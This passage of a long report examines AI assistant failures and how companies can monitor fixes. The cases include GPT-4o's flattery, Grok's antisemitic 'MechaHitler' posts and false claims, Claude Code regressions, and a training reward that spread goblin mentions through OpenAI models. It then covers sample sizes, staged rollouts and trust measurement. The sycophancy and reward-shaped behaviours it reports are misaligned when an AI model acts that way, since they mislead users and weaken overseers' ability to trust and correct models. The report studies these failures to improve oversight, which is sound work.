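The three procedures remain unknown because Anthropic did not promise to publish anything about them. Users could check the reset and did so within hours. The company may be following all its new procedures, and six months without similar faults would be some evidence that it is, but could also be luck.

The promises would have helped more with some of the three faults than with others. The broader tests would probably have caught the harm done by the length limits. Anthropic already knew that lowering Claude's reasoning effort had a downside, but it might have learned sooner from a gradual release how much users minded.

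The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning is the hardest case. It came from a change intended to save processing in old sessions, which Anthropic might not have classed as a risk to intelligence. Without that classification, the change would have skipped both the soak period and the gradual release. The procedures would be more reliable if they applied to every change by default, with a public list of exceptions.

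Claude Code would be a good place to start, because its releases have version numbers. Anthropic could publish the system prompt lines it changed for each version, along with test results from before and after the change. Programmers who found an unlisted change could then point to the version that contained it.

### Grok's published instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised something more open in 2025, which was to publish its chatbot's instructions. The chatbot, Grok, answers questions on the social network X, which Musk also owns. Its first known problem that year came in February, when users discovered that an xAI engineer had instructed it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

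In May, Grok began inserting false claims about crimes against white South Africans into conversations on other subjects, but it seemed to be working normally the next day. As *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* recounts, xAI blamed an employee who had bypassed its code review, but did not name the person or disclose exactly what they had changed. Grok told users that its instructions required it to treat "white genocide" in South Africa as real. A chatbot can easily invent such an explanation, so this was poor evidence of what the instructions said. Grok later questioned whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews, and xAI attributed that to the same unauthorized change.

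xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompt on GitHub. It also said it would add checks to its review process, stop employees from changing the prompt without permission, and monitor Grok constantly.

Less than two months later, Grok had a much worse failure. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI released an update that restored old instructions. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler, posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X.

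On July 9, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put some of the responsibility on users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI apologized two days later and blamed its own code. The company had removed instructions one at a time to find which ones had caused the problem. Those instructions included telling Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok echo hateful posts to keep its replies engaging.

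The May promises guaranteed little, as the July failure shows. xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorized, so a ban on unauthorized changes did not cover it. The added review checks either did not apply to the update or failed to catch it. Monitoring worked to some extent, since xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of July 8. But by its own timeline, Grok stayed online until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later. A promise to suspend Grok within 30 minutes of confirming such posts would have been easier to check and more useful.

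Because xAI published the prompt, outsiders could examine the fix themselves instead of relying on the company's description. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the corrected instructions still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided it had good evidence, and to assume that the media were biased. Readers could therefore see that xAI had kept much of its general approach.

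A published prompt shows only what a company believes, or says, it has told the model. xAI described the old instructions as an unexpected addition from another part of its code. The company could have left them out of a prompt it published in good faith, because it did not know they were there.

A published prompt also shows nothing about training. The Decoder noted that xAI disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it had shaped the model's values. Grok 4's reasoning records showed that it looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about subjects such as abortion. xAI said it would correct this in the model itself, so readers could not have confirmed the correction by reading the prompt. OpenAI's case suggests similar caution, because the prompt line about matching the user's "vibe" turned out not to be a cause of GPT-4o's flattery, though it had looked like an obvious one.

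A company could let users check that its published instructions match the ones in use by attaching a digital fingerprint to each reply. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. The system would calculate the code from the instructions in use, leaving out details that vary between users, such as names and saved memories. Users could then calculate a code from the published text and compare the two. This check might have exposed a mistake like xAI's within minutes. A dishonest company could attach a false code, so an auditor would also have to inspect the system that produces it.

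### What the law can enforce

So far, companies that broke these promises have mostly faced embarrassment, but government officials can make the consequences more serious. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs from their chatbots. They asked the companies to test for such outputs before release, adopt recall procedures, publish timelines for responding to problems, and notify users who had been exposed. They also asked that independent auditors be able to publish their findings without a company's approval. The companies had until January 16, 2026 to say whether they would commit to these measures.

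The letter did not create any new legal duties, but meeting its requests would fill many of the gaps in the two tables above. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's launch records could say whether a bad sycophancy score had ever delayed an update. The attorneys general also warned the companies that such outputs might already break state laws, which made it harder for any of them to claim later that nobody had raised the problem.

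The June 2026 subpoena to OpenAI described earlier has more force because it demands internal records, which could include unpublished test results. The investigation does not establish that the company did anything wrong, and the public may learn what the records contain only if the case leads to a lawsuit or a detailed settlement.

Consumer protection law can apply to promises as well as products. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A company would risk such action if it falsely claimed "We test every update for flattery", but a regulator would struggle to disprove a statement as vague as "We are working to improve our tests".

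Facebook's experience shows how expensive breaking a commitment can be. The Federal Trade Commission accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy, and in 2012 it finalized an order governing Facebook's future conduct. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. The penalty was large because Facebook was legally bound by specific terms, but it came seven years after the order, by which time an AI company would probably have replaced the model in question many times.

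If this kind of enforcement punishes companies for breaking precise promises but not vague ones, their lawyers will advise them to be vague. Lawmakers can reduce that incentive by requiring every large company to make certain commitments. SB 53, a California law signed in September 2025, did this for catastrophic risks by requiring large developers of advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It was not written for faults like flattery, so promises about an assistant's personality remained mostly voluntary.

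Large customers, such as a bank or hospital buying thousands of subscriptions, could act before any legislation by writing contracts that require the Flattery Test, advance notice of changes, and a refund if the company releases an update without publishing the result. Individual users lack that bargaining power, but they would benefit if the company published the results for everyone.

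## Monitoring the assistant after the fix

Tests before a release use prompts that somebody thought to write, and they usually end when the new version goes live. A company learns whether a fix worked, and whether it caused a new problem, by monitoring the assistant as real users talk to it. No AI company seems to have published a full procedure for monitoring an assistant's personality. The best guides are ordinary statistics and a few cases in which companies or outsiders noticed a change late.

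### A baseline and a list of behaviors

A company first needs a baseline, a record of how the assistant behaved before the fix. In April 2025, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had no earlier scores to compare with the restored version's. A company in the same position can still create them if it has kept the withdrawn version, by running that version, the restored one and a few older ones on the same prompts. It should store the replies as well as the scores so that it can rescore the old replies if it improves its method.

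Later figures are of little use unless the company uses the same method each time. When OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT had problematic exchanges with users, Georgetown Law objected that the company had not described its method in detail or committed to regular updates. OpenAI also warned that future figures might not be comparable with these. When a company changes its method, it can avoid most of this problem by using the old and new methods side by side for a month.

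Open praise may be the wrong behavior to track when monitoring an assistant for flattery. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which about 2,400 people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to an over-affirming one became surer that the other person was at fault and less inclined to make amends. When the researchers kept the content but made the delivery more neutral, the effect was the same. An update that only makes the assistant's tone more neutral could therefore pass a test for gushing language and still do as much harm as before.

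The software engineer Sean Goedecke suspects that newer models have learned to flatter educated users more subtly, for instance by disagreeing without making them feel stupid. He offers no measurements, but a company could test this by describing the same quarrel to the assistant twice, once from each side. If the assistant tells both people they are right, it is flattering them, even if its tone is dry. The company could also object to a correct answer without giving a reason and see whether the assistant abandons it. Fortune (2025) lists switching to an inaccurate answer when challenged among the effects of sycophancy.

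Testers should run these checks through the app that people use, because API tests can overstate or understate bad behavior in the app. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants pasted a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT for 20 turns at a time, then ran the same scenarios through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less, and it behaved worse in the app than through the API.

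Monitoring also needs to cover long conversations. In the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A short test would have favored GPT-4o, although a user who is getting worse needs help most near the end of the conversation.

### How many trials it takes

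Suppose the restored assistant gives an honest assessment in 80% of test conversations and a later update does so in 77%. The update may be worse, or it may have been unlucky. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of trials needed for each version is then roughly

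n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen significance and power. For 80% and 77%, the part in square brackets is 0.337. Dividing it by 0.0009 and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 2,940.

| Rates to tell apart | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 77% and 80% | 2,940 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

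The required sample size grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A company running a few hundred tasks could easily miss a decline as small as the 3% that Anthropic eventually found on one test of Claude Code. The 400-conversation Flattery Test imagined earlier is large enough to enforce a fixed limit, but a company using it to compare two versions could reliably detect a rise from 6% only if the rate reached about 12%.

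The last row matters most for serious harm. If an assistant encourages people to stop their medication in one of every 1,000 relevant conversations, and an update doubles that rate, the company needs about 23,500 relevant conversations with each version to have a good chance of noticing the increase. ChatGPT has enough users to supply that many, but a researcher typing messages by hand can't produce them.

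These figures also hold only if each trial is independent, but replies within one conversation resemble each other, because an assistant that has started flattering someone tends to continue. If the correlation between replies is 0.2, a conversation of 20 replies contains about as much information as four independent replies. The audit's 1,120 replies came from 56 conversations, 14 for each combination of model and interface. That is enough to make a fortyfold difference believable, but not a difference of a few percent.

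A test that finds no failures can still miss a low failure rate. If an assistant flatters users in 1% of conversations, there is about a 5% chance that 300 test conversations will all be clean (0.99 to the power of 300). A perfect score on 300 trials therefore leaves open a true rate of nearly 1%, which would mean nearly 100,000 flattering conversations in every 10 million. When every trial is clean, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of the highest plausible rate, as long as there are at least a few dozen trials.

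Most public checks of a fix are far smaller. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist tried five ways to make ChatGPT flatter and agree. Five clean results would still have been compatible with flattery in 45% of conversations. Five flattering results would have been much more informative, because they would almost never occur if flattery were rare. A handful of examples can therefore show that a fault still exists, but not that it has gone. A few alarming screenshots can't show that the fault is common either, because people share the worst replies out of many millions.

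### Stages and stopping rules

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users in about a day, before the weekend when OpenAI was weighing the complaints. In a staged rollout, a company releases an update to growing shares of users and checks the results between steps. It might start with 1% of users for three days, move to 10% for a week, and then to half. If it picks the users at random, it can compare people using the old and new versions in the same week. For a service with 500 million weekly users, 1% is 5 million people, enough to reveal quite rare faults.

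A staged rollout suits the next update better than the fix. If the faulty version is dangerous, a company cannot justify leaving anyone on it just to get a clean comparison. It should restore the old version for everyone and compare the result with saved replies.

The company should also decide in advance which results would stop a rollout. OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease about GPT-4o against good A/B results at the last moment, when everyone involved had reasons to go ahead. A rule written beforehand, with invented numbers, might read:

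We will stop the rollout and restore the earlier version within a day if the new one sides with both people in a quarrel at least 3 percentage points more often, or gives dangerous medical encouragement at least twice as often. The engineer on duty can do this without further approval.

The rule has to allow for repeated checking. A company that checks for a significant difference five times during a rollout, using the usual 5% threshold each time, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. With ten checks, the chance is about 19%. Using a threshold of about 1.6% for each of five evenly spaced checks brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to 5%.

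For severe harms, a company might reasonably keep the looser threshold and accept more false alarms, because pausing an update for a few days causes little disruption. It should be stricter about when a test ends, and fix the number of trials in advance so that it can't extend a disappointing test until the bad result disappears.

### Real conversations and complaints

Some faults appear only in conversations that testers didn't anticipate, so a company also needs to sample real ones. People tell assistants about their illnesses and marriages, and they may reasonably object to strangers reading those conversations. The company could tell users about the sampling, let them opt out, and remove names from the sample. Software could score the replies so that staff mostly see counts. A few trained reviewers would read a small part of the sample, and the company would delete the whole sample after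 a fixed period.

Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity. Someone who knew the bakery owner from the earlier example could recognize her from the rent, the street and the second shop. Opting out can also bias the sample, because people with the most to hide may be the most likely to opt out. The company should publish the share of users it could not sample.

Changes in rare behavior are also hard to detect with automatic scoring. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and the scoring software catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 replies, it would flag about 1,090, of which only 90 would be harmful. If the true rate then doubled, the share of flagged replies would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. The company would need about 222,000 replies per version to detect the change, instead of the 23,500 it would need with error-free scoring. Human reviewers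 can reduce that number by checking the flagged replies, which is a good reason to let a few reviewers read some of those replies.

Complaints can reveal a fault that nobody was testing for, although they cannot measure how common it is. In the Claude Code episode, users described real faults for weeks while Anthropic could not reproduce them. A complaint form that automatically recorded the version, settings and length of the session might have helped separate the three causes, since each affected different people. The company could then count complaints per 100,000 sessions of each kind, so that an increase in usage would not be mistaken for an increase in faults.

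Flattery needs the sampling more than most faults do, because flattered users seldom complain.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change in the company's models that none of its tests covered. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not consider this especially alarming at the time.

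Outsiders could hardly have confirmed that rise, whereas OpenAI could count words across its own traffic. If the word had gone from appearing in 1 of every 10,000 replies to 2.75, a 175% increase, outsiders would have needed about 96,000 replies from each version to confirm it.

The habit grew, and by March 2026, when GPT-5.4 was released, some users were finding goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI investigated again and found that the words were concentrated among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

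The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced during training that contained the creature words with answers that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

OpenAI had applied that reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. According to OpenAI, training rewarded a playful style, some of the rewarded answers happened to mention goblins, and the model began mentioning them more often. OpenAI then reinforced the habit by reusing the model's answers as training examples. It found many goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

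In mid-March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy option.

As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo reports that the instruction appeared twice in a prompt OpenAI had posted publicly. OpenAI published its explanation on April 29.

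OpenAI took about four months after the November count to find the cause, and in that time the habit spread to another model. The goblin habit did little harm, but a tendency to agree with frightened or deluded users could spread in the same way. OpenAI might have found the source sooner if it had broken down the November figures by personality setting, which would have taken little extra work.

A company could also automatically compare the frequency of every common word between versions, instead of waiting for an employee to notice a change. It would need a strict threshold, because testing 10,000 words at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms. It would also need people to read examples of how the words are used. When OpenAI looked for other creatures, it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

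### What outsiders can check

Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, ran his own tests after the GPT-4o rollback and described them in a post on May 8, 2025. He asked what a sycophancy test would have shown before the release. The answer matters because a test that would have missed the flattery in that release cannot show that its replacement is free of it. But OpenAI had already removed the withdrawn version from ChatGPT, so outsiders could no longer test it there. A company could solve this by giving vetted researchers access to the version it withdrew.

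Other outsiders run the same tests every day and look for declines. AI Stupid Level's *Methodology* describes one of the more thorough trackers, which has been running since August 2025 and covers 28 models. The tracker gives each model seven programming tasks every four hours, with seven attempts at each, and runs the resulting code. It tests reasoning and tool use once a day.

To detect a gradual decline, the tracker adds up how far each day's score falls below the running average, ignoring the first point of each shortfall. It raises an alarm when the total passes 30 points. A lasting drop of five points adds about four points a day, so the alarm should go off around the eighth day. The operators simulated how often this method would detect a decline within 30 days.

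| Typical daily variation | 3-point drop detected | 5-point drop detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91% | 100% | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88% | 100% | One in about 4,400 days |
| 5 points | 84% | 98% | One in about 180 days |

Few AI companies publish anything comparable about their own monitoring. The operators also admit that they will miss lasting drops of about two points or less. Until September 2026, their separate hourly check reported an incident whenever a model's daily average fell by 10%, without testing whether chance could explain the drop. The operators retracted all 446 incidents it had reported.

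AI Stupid Level keeps its programming tasks private because AI companies optimized for them when they were public. This makes the scores harder to game, but outsiders have to trust that the tasks are fair. The site takes no money from the companies it measures, but it sells subscriptions and a service that chooses between models for its customers, so it benefits when people worry about silent declines.

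Dylan Brown has a clearer conflict of interest. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, he reported that Claude Code's daily pass rate had fallen from a baseline of 65% to about 52%, and he advised readers not to depend on one company's model. He sells access to more than 20 models, which he disclosed at the end of the post.

Brown sensibly warned against drawing conclusions from a single bad day. If a tracker ran 50 tasks a day, for example, a model with a true pass rate of 65% would score anywhere from about 52% to 78% on most days. Someone who compared each of 95 days with the baseline at the 5% significance level would also expect about five false alarms.

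Brown used SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Some reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones. This distorts a model's score more than it distorts changes in the score, since the same broken problems come up every time. Passing the automatic tests also doesn't guarantee useful work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes, and they judged many that had passed the tests not good enough to accept.

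The larger weakness for monitoring a personality update is that these trackers mostly measure competence, often through the API. LLM Weather Report's *About & Methodology* explains that the tracker sends each model single questions with a one-line system prompt and no further conversation. This makes changes to the underlying model easier to detect, but the tracker cannot detect a new system prompt, memory feature or routing rule in the app. The flattering GPT-4o could have passed such tests comfortably, since OpenAI chose it partly for its good scores.

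An outside group could usefully track the assistant's personality by holding the same long conversations in the app every month and publishing the replies. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports a similar test done by hand, in which the two human graders agreed only moderately on individual replies (a correlation of 0.41). Running such a test regularly would be expensive, though a consumer group or university could probably afford it.

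### When the correction goes too far

A company that watches only for the old fault can miss the opposite one, as OpenAI did with users' names. According to Keverenge, the company told ChatGPT to use names less often after people complained in September 2026 that nearly every response began with theirs. On November 24, *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported the arrival of a new model. Soon afterward, people complained that ChatGPT never used their names. One user counted six conversations in which it didn't. In another case, ChatGPT remembered someone's preferred nickname but used generic pet names instead.

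When announcing the fix, Justin Bleuel of OpenAI thanked the user who had done the counting. Keverenge reported the fix on December 8, two weeks after the new model arrived.

Six conversations without a name are stronger evidence of a change if ChatGPT used names often before. If it had still been using them in half of its conversations, six in a row without one would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If it had been using them in a fifth, that would happen about 26% of the time. Given the complaints in September, the count was decent evidence that something had changed for that user, but it could not show how many others had the same problem.

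OpenAI could have caught both faults by setting an upper and a lower limit, for example by requiring the assistant to use names in 5% to 30% of conversations with people who had given one. It would also have needed to check how name use varied between people, because an assistant that used one person's name constantly and never used nine other people's would meet that target on average but annoy most of them.

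Monitoring for flattery also needs limits on both praise for unsound plans and criticism of sound ones, as in the Flattery Test. A company could write equal numbers of sound and unsound plans, have the assistant assess them, and report the two error rates separately. If a fix cuts praise for unsound plans from 30% to 5% but raises criticism of sound ones from 5% to 40%, the company has mostly replaced one error with another.

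The timing of the complaints about names suggests that a correction written for one model can cause problems in the next. OpenAI had written its instruction for the previous model, and Levytam lists better instruction following among the new model's improvements. If OpenAI carried the instruction over, the new model may have followed it more strictly, though the company has not confirmed this. The instruction about goblins could also become unsuitable when the model changes, since OpenAI wrote it for a model with a particular habit. A company should retest its old corrections whenever it changes the model and delete those it no longer needs.

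## Measuring whether trust has returned

Monitoring can show that an assistant has stopped flattering people, but not whether they are willing to depend on it again. A company has to infer that willingness from what users say and do, and every common measure of it is incomplete.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trust surveys | How willing people say they are to depend on the assistant or its maker | What they do, and whether the trust is deserved |
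| Continued use | Whether people still find the assistant worth opening | People with no alternative, and people who now ask it only trivial questions |
| Cancellations | A deliberate decision to leave | Free users, and the reason for leaving |
| Checking answers | How far people rely on an answer by itself | Whether the answer needed checking |
| Complaints | Faults that users notice and bother to report | Flattery they enjoyed, and people who gave up complaining |
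| Online sentiment | The mood of vocal users, within hours | Everyone who doesn't post |

### What users say and what they do

The wording of a survey question determines which kind of trust it measures. The polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust an AI brand "to do the right thing" (Laughlin, 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*). That question is mostly about the company's integrity, and someone could answer "not much" while still relying on its assistant for tax advice. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a tool that warns people about risks while they use chatbots, asked participants about their trust in chatbots generally. It later asked whether their answers reflected the chatbot or their experience of using it with the tool. A company surveying people after a rollback could similarly ask whether they were thinking of the assistant or its maker.

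Trust ratings also depend on when people give them. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated their conversations with language models and then rated them again about 44 hours later. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. Some participants had tried the advice in the meantime or had asked someone else. A survey shown at the end of a chat would miss these changes, and people who were flattered can take much longer than two days to reconsider. The bakery owner might not lower her rating until she had paid several months' rent on the second shop.

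Continued use is easier to count but harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) cited data showing that one in five AI users now uses several apps. Someone who has stopped trusting ChatGPT with medical questions may take those to Claude and keep asking ChatGPT for recipes, and OpenAI would still count them as an active user. Heavy use can be a bad sign. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may only be because unhappy people use it more.

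Cancellations are more informative because leaving takes some effort, but they seldom come with a reason. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reported that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on February 28, 2026 as on the day before. The military contract that OpenAI had just announced is a more likely cause than the retirement of GPT-4o 15 days earlier, but an analyst who had missed the news might have blamed the retirement. The surge also had less effect on use than its size suggested. The number of daily users in the United States fell by 13% that Saturday, but shortly afterwards it was only 2% lower than a week before.

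How often people check answers is the measure closest to the definition of trust, because people check when they are unwilling to depend on an answer. Asking them how often they check is unreliable. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they verified everything a model told them, yet accepted its summaries uncritically. A company would do better to observe the behavior, for example by counting how often users open the sources behind an answer. Less checking is not necessarily better, because a user who has just learned that the assistant flattered people has good reason to check more.

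Complaints and online posts are a poor measure of trust, partly because people who are angry about flattery often don't mention trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found a trust problem in only 1.29% of the Reddit discussions it examined.

### Comparing the assistant with a rival

Trust in an assistant can change for reasons unrelated to its update. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students who were learning to use a coding assistant. Nearly half trusted it more after a first lecture, but reports of falling trust became more common after they had used it for a project. Nothing had been rolled back, but a company that surveyed those students before and after an update could easily have mistaken this ordinary change for a reaction to the update.

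Surveying a rival assistant's users on the same dates removes some of this drift. In an invented example, users rate their trust on a seven-point scale.

| Average trust | Before the update | Just after the failure | Three months after the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected assistant | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Rival | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Trust in the affected assistant fell by 0.8 points and trust in the rival fell by 0.1, a net loss of 0.7. Trust in the affected assistant then rose by 0.5 while trust in the rival stayed level. About 71% of the net loss was therefore recovered (0.5 ÷ 0.7), leaving 0.2 points missing. Statisticians call this method, which subtracts the rival's change from the affected assistant's, difference in differences.

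The calculation assumes that without the failure, both assistants would have followed the same trend. It also assumes that the failure did not affect the rival, which is doubtful. News of a flattering chatbot may make people suspicious of every chatbot, in which case the rival's drop of 0.1 was part of the damage. The loss would then be the full 0.8, and about 63% of it would have come back. The calculation can also overstate the damage, if disappointed users move to the rival and praise it. Comparing the assistant with several rivals would help, because the failure is unlikely to affect them all equally.

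A change in trust can mislead if it is reported without the levels before and after. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) used difference in differences to study an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. People who used the interface rated the advice as less accurate than a control group did, both before a debriefing and after it, when the ratings were 3.15 and 3.93. But their rating fell by 0.61 points, while the control group's fell by 0.98, so the changes alone could suggest that the interface had protected trust.

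### Keeping track of people who leave

Surveys of current users have a worse problem, because the users with the least trust are the most likely to leave. In another invented example, an assistant has 100 users after a bad update. Eighty rate their trust at 5 and twenty rate it at 2, for an average of 4.4. If the twenty then cancel, the average rises to 5.0, and the company can report a 0.6-point increase in trust even though nobody has changed their mind.

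The example is extreme, but the direction of the effect is realistic. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found that university students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more. When occasional users leave, average trust among the remaining users will therefore tend to rise, even if nobody's trust has changed.

The remedy is to keep surveying the same 100 people, including those who stopped using the assistant. YouGov, another polling company, partly does this by including former users in a satisfaction score, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*. Former users may not know about the fix, so their answers reflect whether the company has regained its reputation with them more than whether they would trust the restored assistant if they tried it.

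New users also distort the average. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 700 million in July, according to OpenAI figures collected in TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). So at least 300 million of the July users, or about 43%, had not been weekly users in February. Most of these newcomers had probably never used the version that OpenAI withdrew in April, and a survey of all users in July would have counted their unaffected opinions as part of a recovery.

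### Why an honest assistant can score lower

Even a perfect survey of the right people could mislead after a company removes flattery, because flattery itself raises trust. The largest set of experiments on this is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned earlier of about 2,400 people and their personal conflicts. In its most realistic part, 800 people each talked with a chatbot about a real quarrel over eight exchanges, and the chatbot either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Across the experiments that compared trust in the chatbots, people rated their trust in the flattering one 6% to 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to return to it. Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair".

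In the live conversations, trust differed by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, twice the remaining 0.2-point shortfall in the example with the rival. That shortfall could mean that users have not forgiven the company, or only that the assistant no longer tells them they are right. But the experiments probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary fix, because they compared against a chatbot that disapproved of people's actions and included no neutral version.

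In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared flattery with an assistant's normal behavior. They made four versions of one OpenAI model by giving it different instructions, then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version. They also tested how often each version gave a correct answer after repeated pressure to change it.

| Version | Correct under pressure | Average trust (out of 5) |
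|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.26 |
| Told to flatter strongly | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version above |

The most accurate version had the lower trust score of the two versions with reported averages, and flattery beyond the model's normal level did not increase trust. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. If the tone was at fault, a company that has rolled back an update can win back the lost points by making its honest assistant warmer, but if people simply want agreement, it has to accept a lower score.

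The appeal of flattery does not seem to wear off quickly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people talk about personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those assigned a sycophantic one felt increasingly understood by it, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

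Other experiments found that flattery lowers trust, usually when people can see it. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies that ranged from critical to gushing. Trust was highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell when the praise became excessive. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated compliments from changes of position in an experiment with 224 people. A chatbot that complimented users and changed its position to match theirs lost trust, while one that changed its position in a neutral tone gained it. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a model's help. Those whose model agreed with false statements relied on it only 58% of the time and said they trusted it less.

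People often don't notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most of the 24 participants could not tell a sycophantic chatbot from an ordinary one while solving problems with both, and they rated the two equally reliable.

These results are consistent if flattery lowers trust when users recognize it and raises trust when they don't. A company that withdraws an absurdly flattering version, such as the GPT-4o update, should then gain trust from users who recognized the flattery and lose some from users who were enjoying it. The fix that produces the highest trust ratings might be the kind Adler warned about, which removes only the obvious flattery. Trust ratings therefore mean little after a rollback unless the company publishes them alongside its test results for flattery.

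A better target is whether users trust sound advice more than unsound advice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users judge ten pieces of advice from an assistant, seven sound and three unsound. Before the rollback, they accept 90% of the sound advice and 80% of the unsound. Afterwards, they accept 85% and 40%. Their overall acceptance falls from 87% to about 72%, which would look like a serious loss of trust on a chart of reliance, even though they now reject most of the unsound advice.

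### ChatGPT after April 2025

The available figures show no lasting fall in ChatGPT's use after the GPT-4o rollback. The Decoder's *ChatGPT continues to dominate the chatbot market with 5.49 billion visits* put ChatGPT far ahead of every rival in May 2025, and its weekly users kept growing through July. These figures don't rule out damage from the episode. If 5 million people had left in disgust, they would have been 1% of ChatGPT's users at the time, and new users would have replaced them many times over.

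Trust surveys are hardly more useful. Morning Consult was already tracking AI brands every day, so it may have the best record of public opinion during that week. But Laughlin's report compares April 2025 with April 2026, and two readings a year apart cannot show a fall and a recovery. The flattering version was also in use during the last week of April 2025, so that month is a poor baseline. Morning Consult also collects only 700 to 5,000 answers per brand per country each month, and with 700, chance alone could produce a change of up to about five percentage points between two months.

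The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that ChatGPT led other AI brands on trust, as it had in the previous year's survey. That makes a lasting collapse in trust unlikely, but ChatGPT could have lost some trust and still ranked first, and an annual survey would miss any loss that was reversed within a few months.

### The "Code Orange" of October 2025

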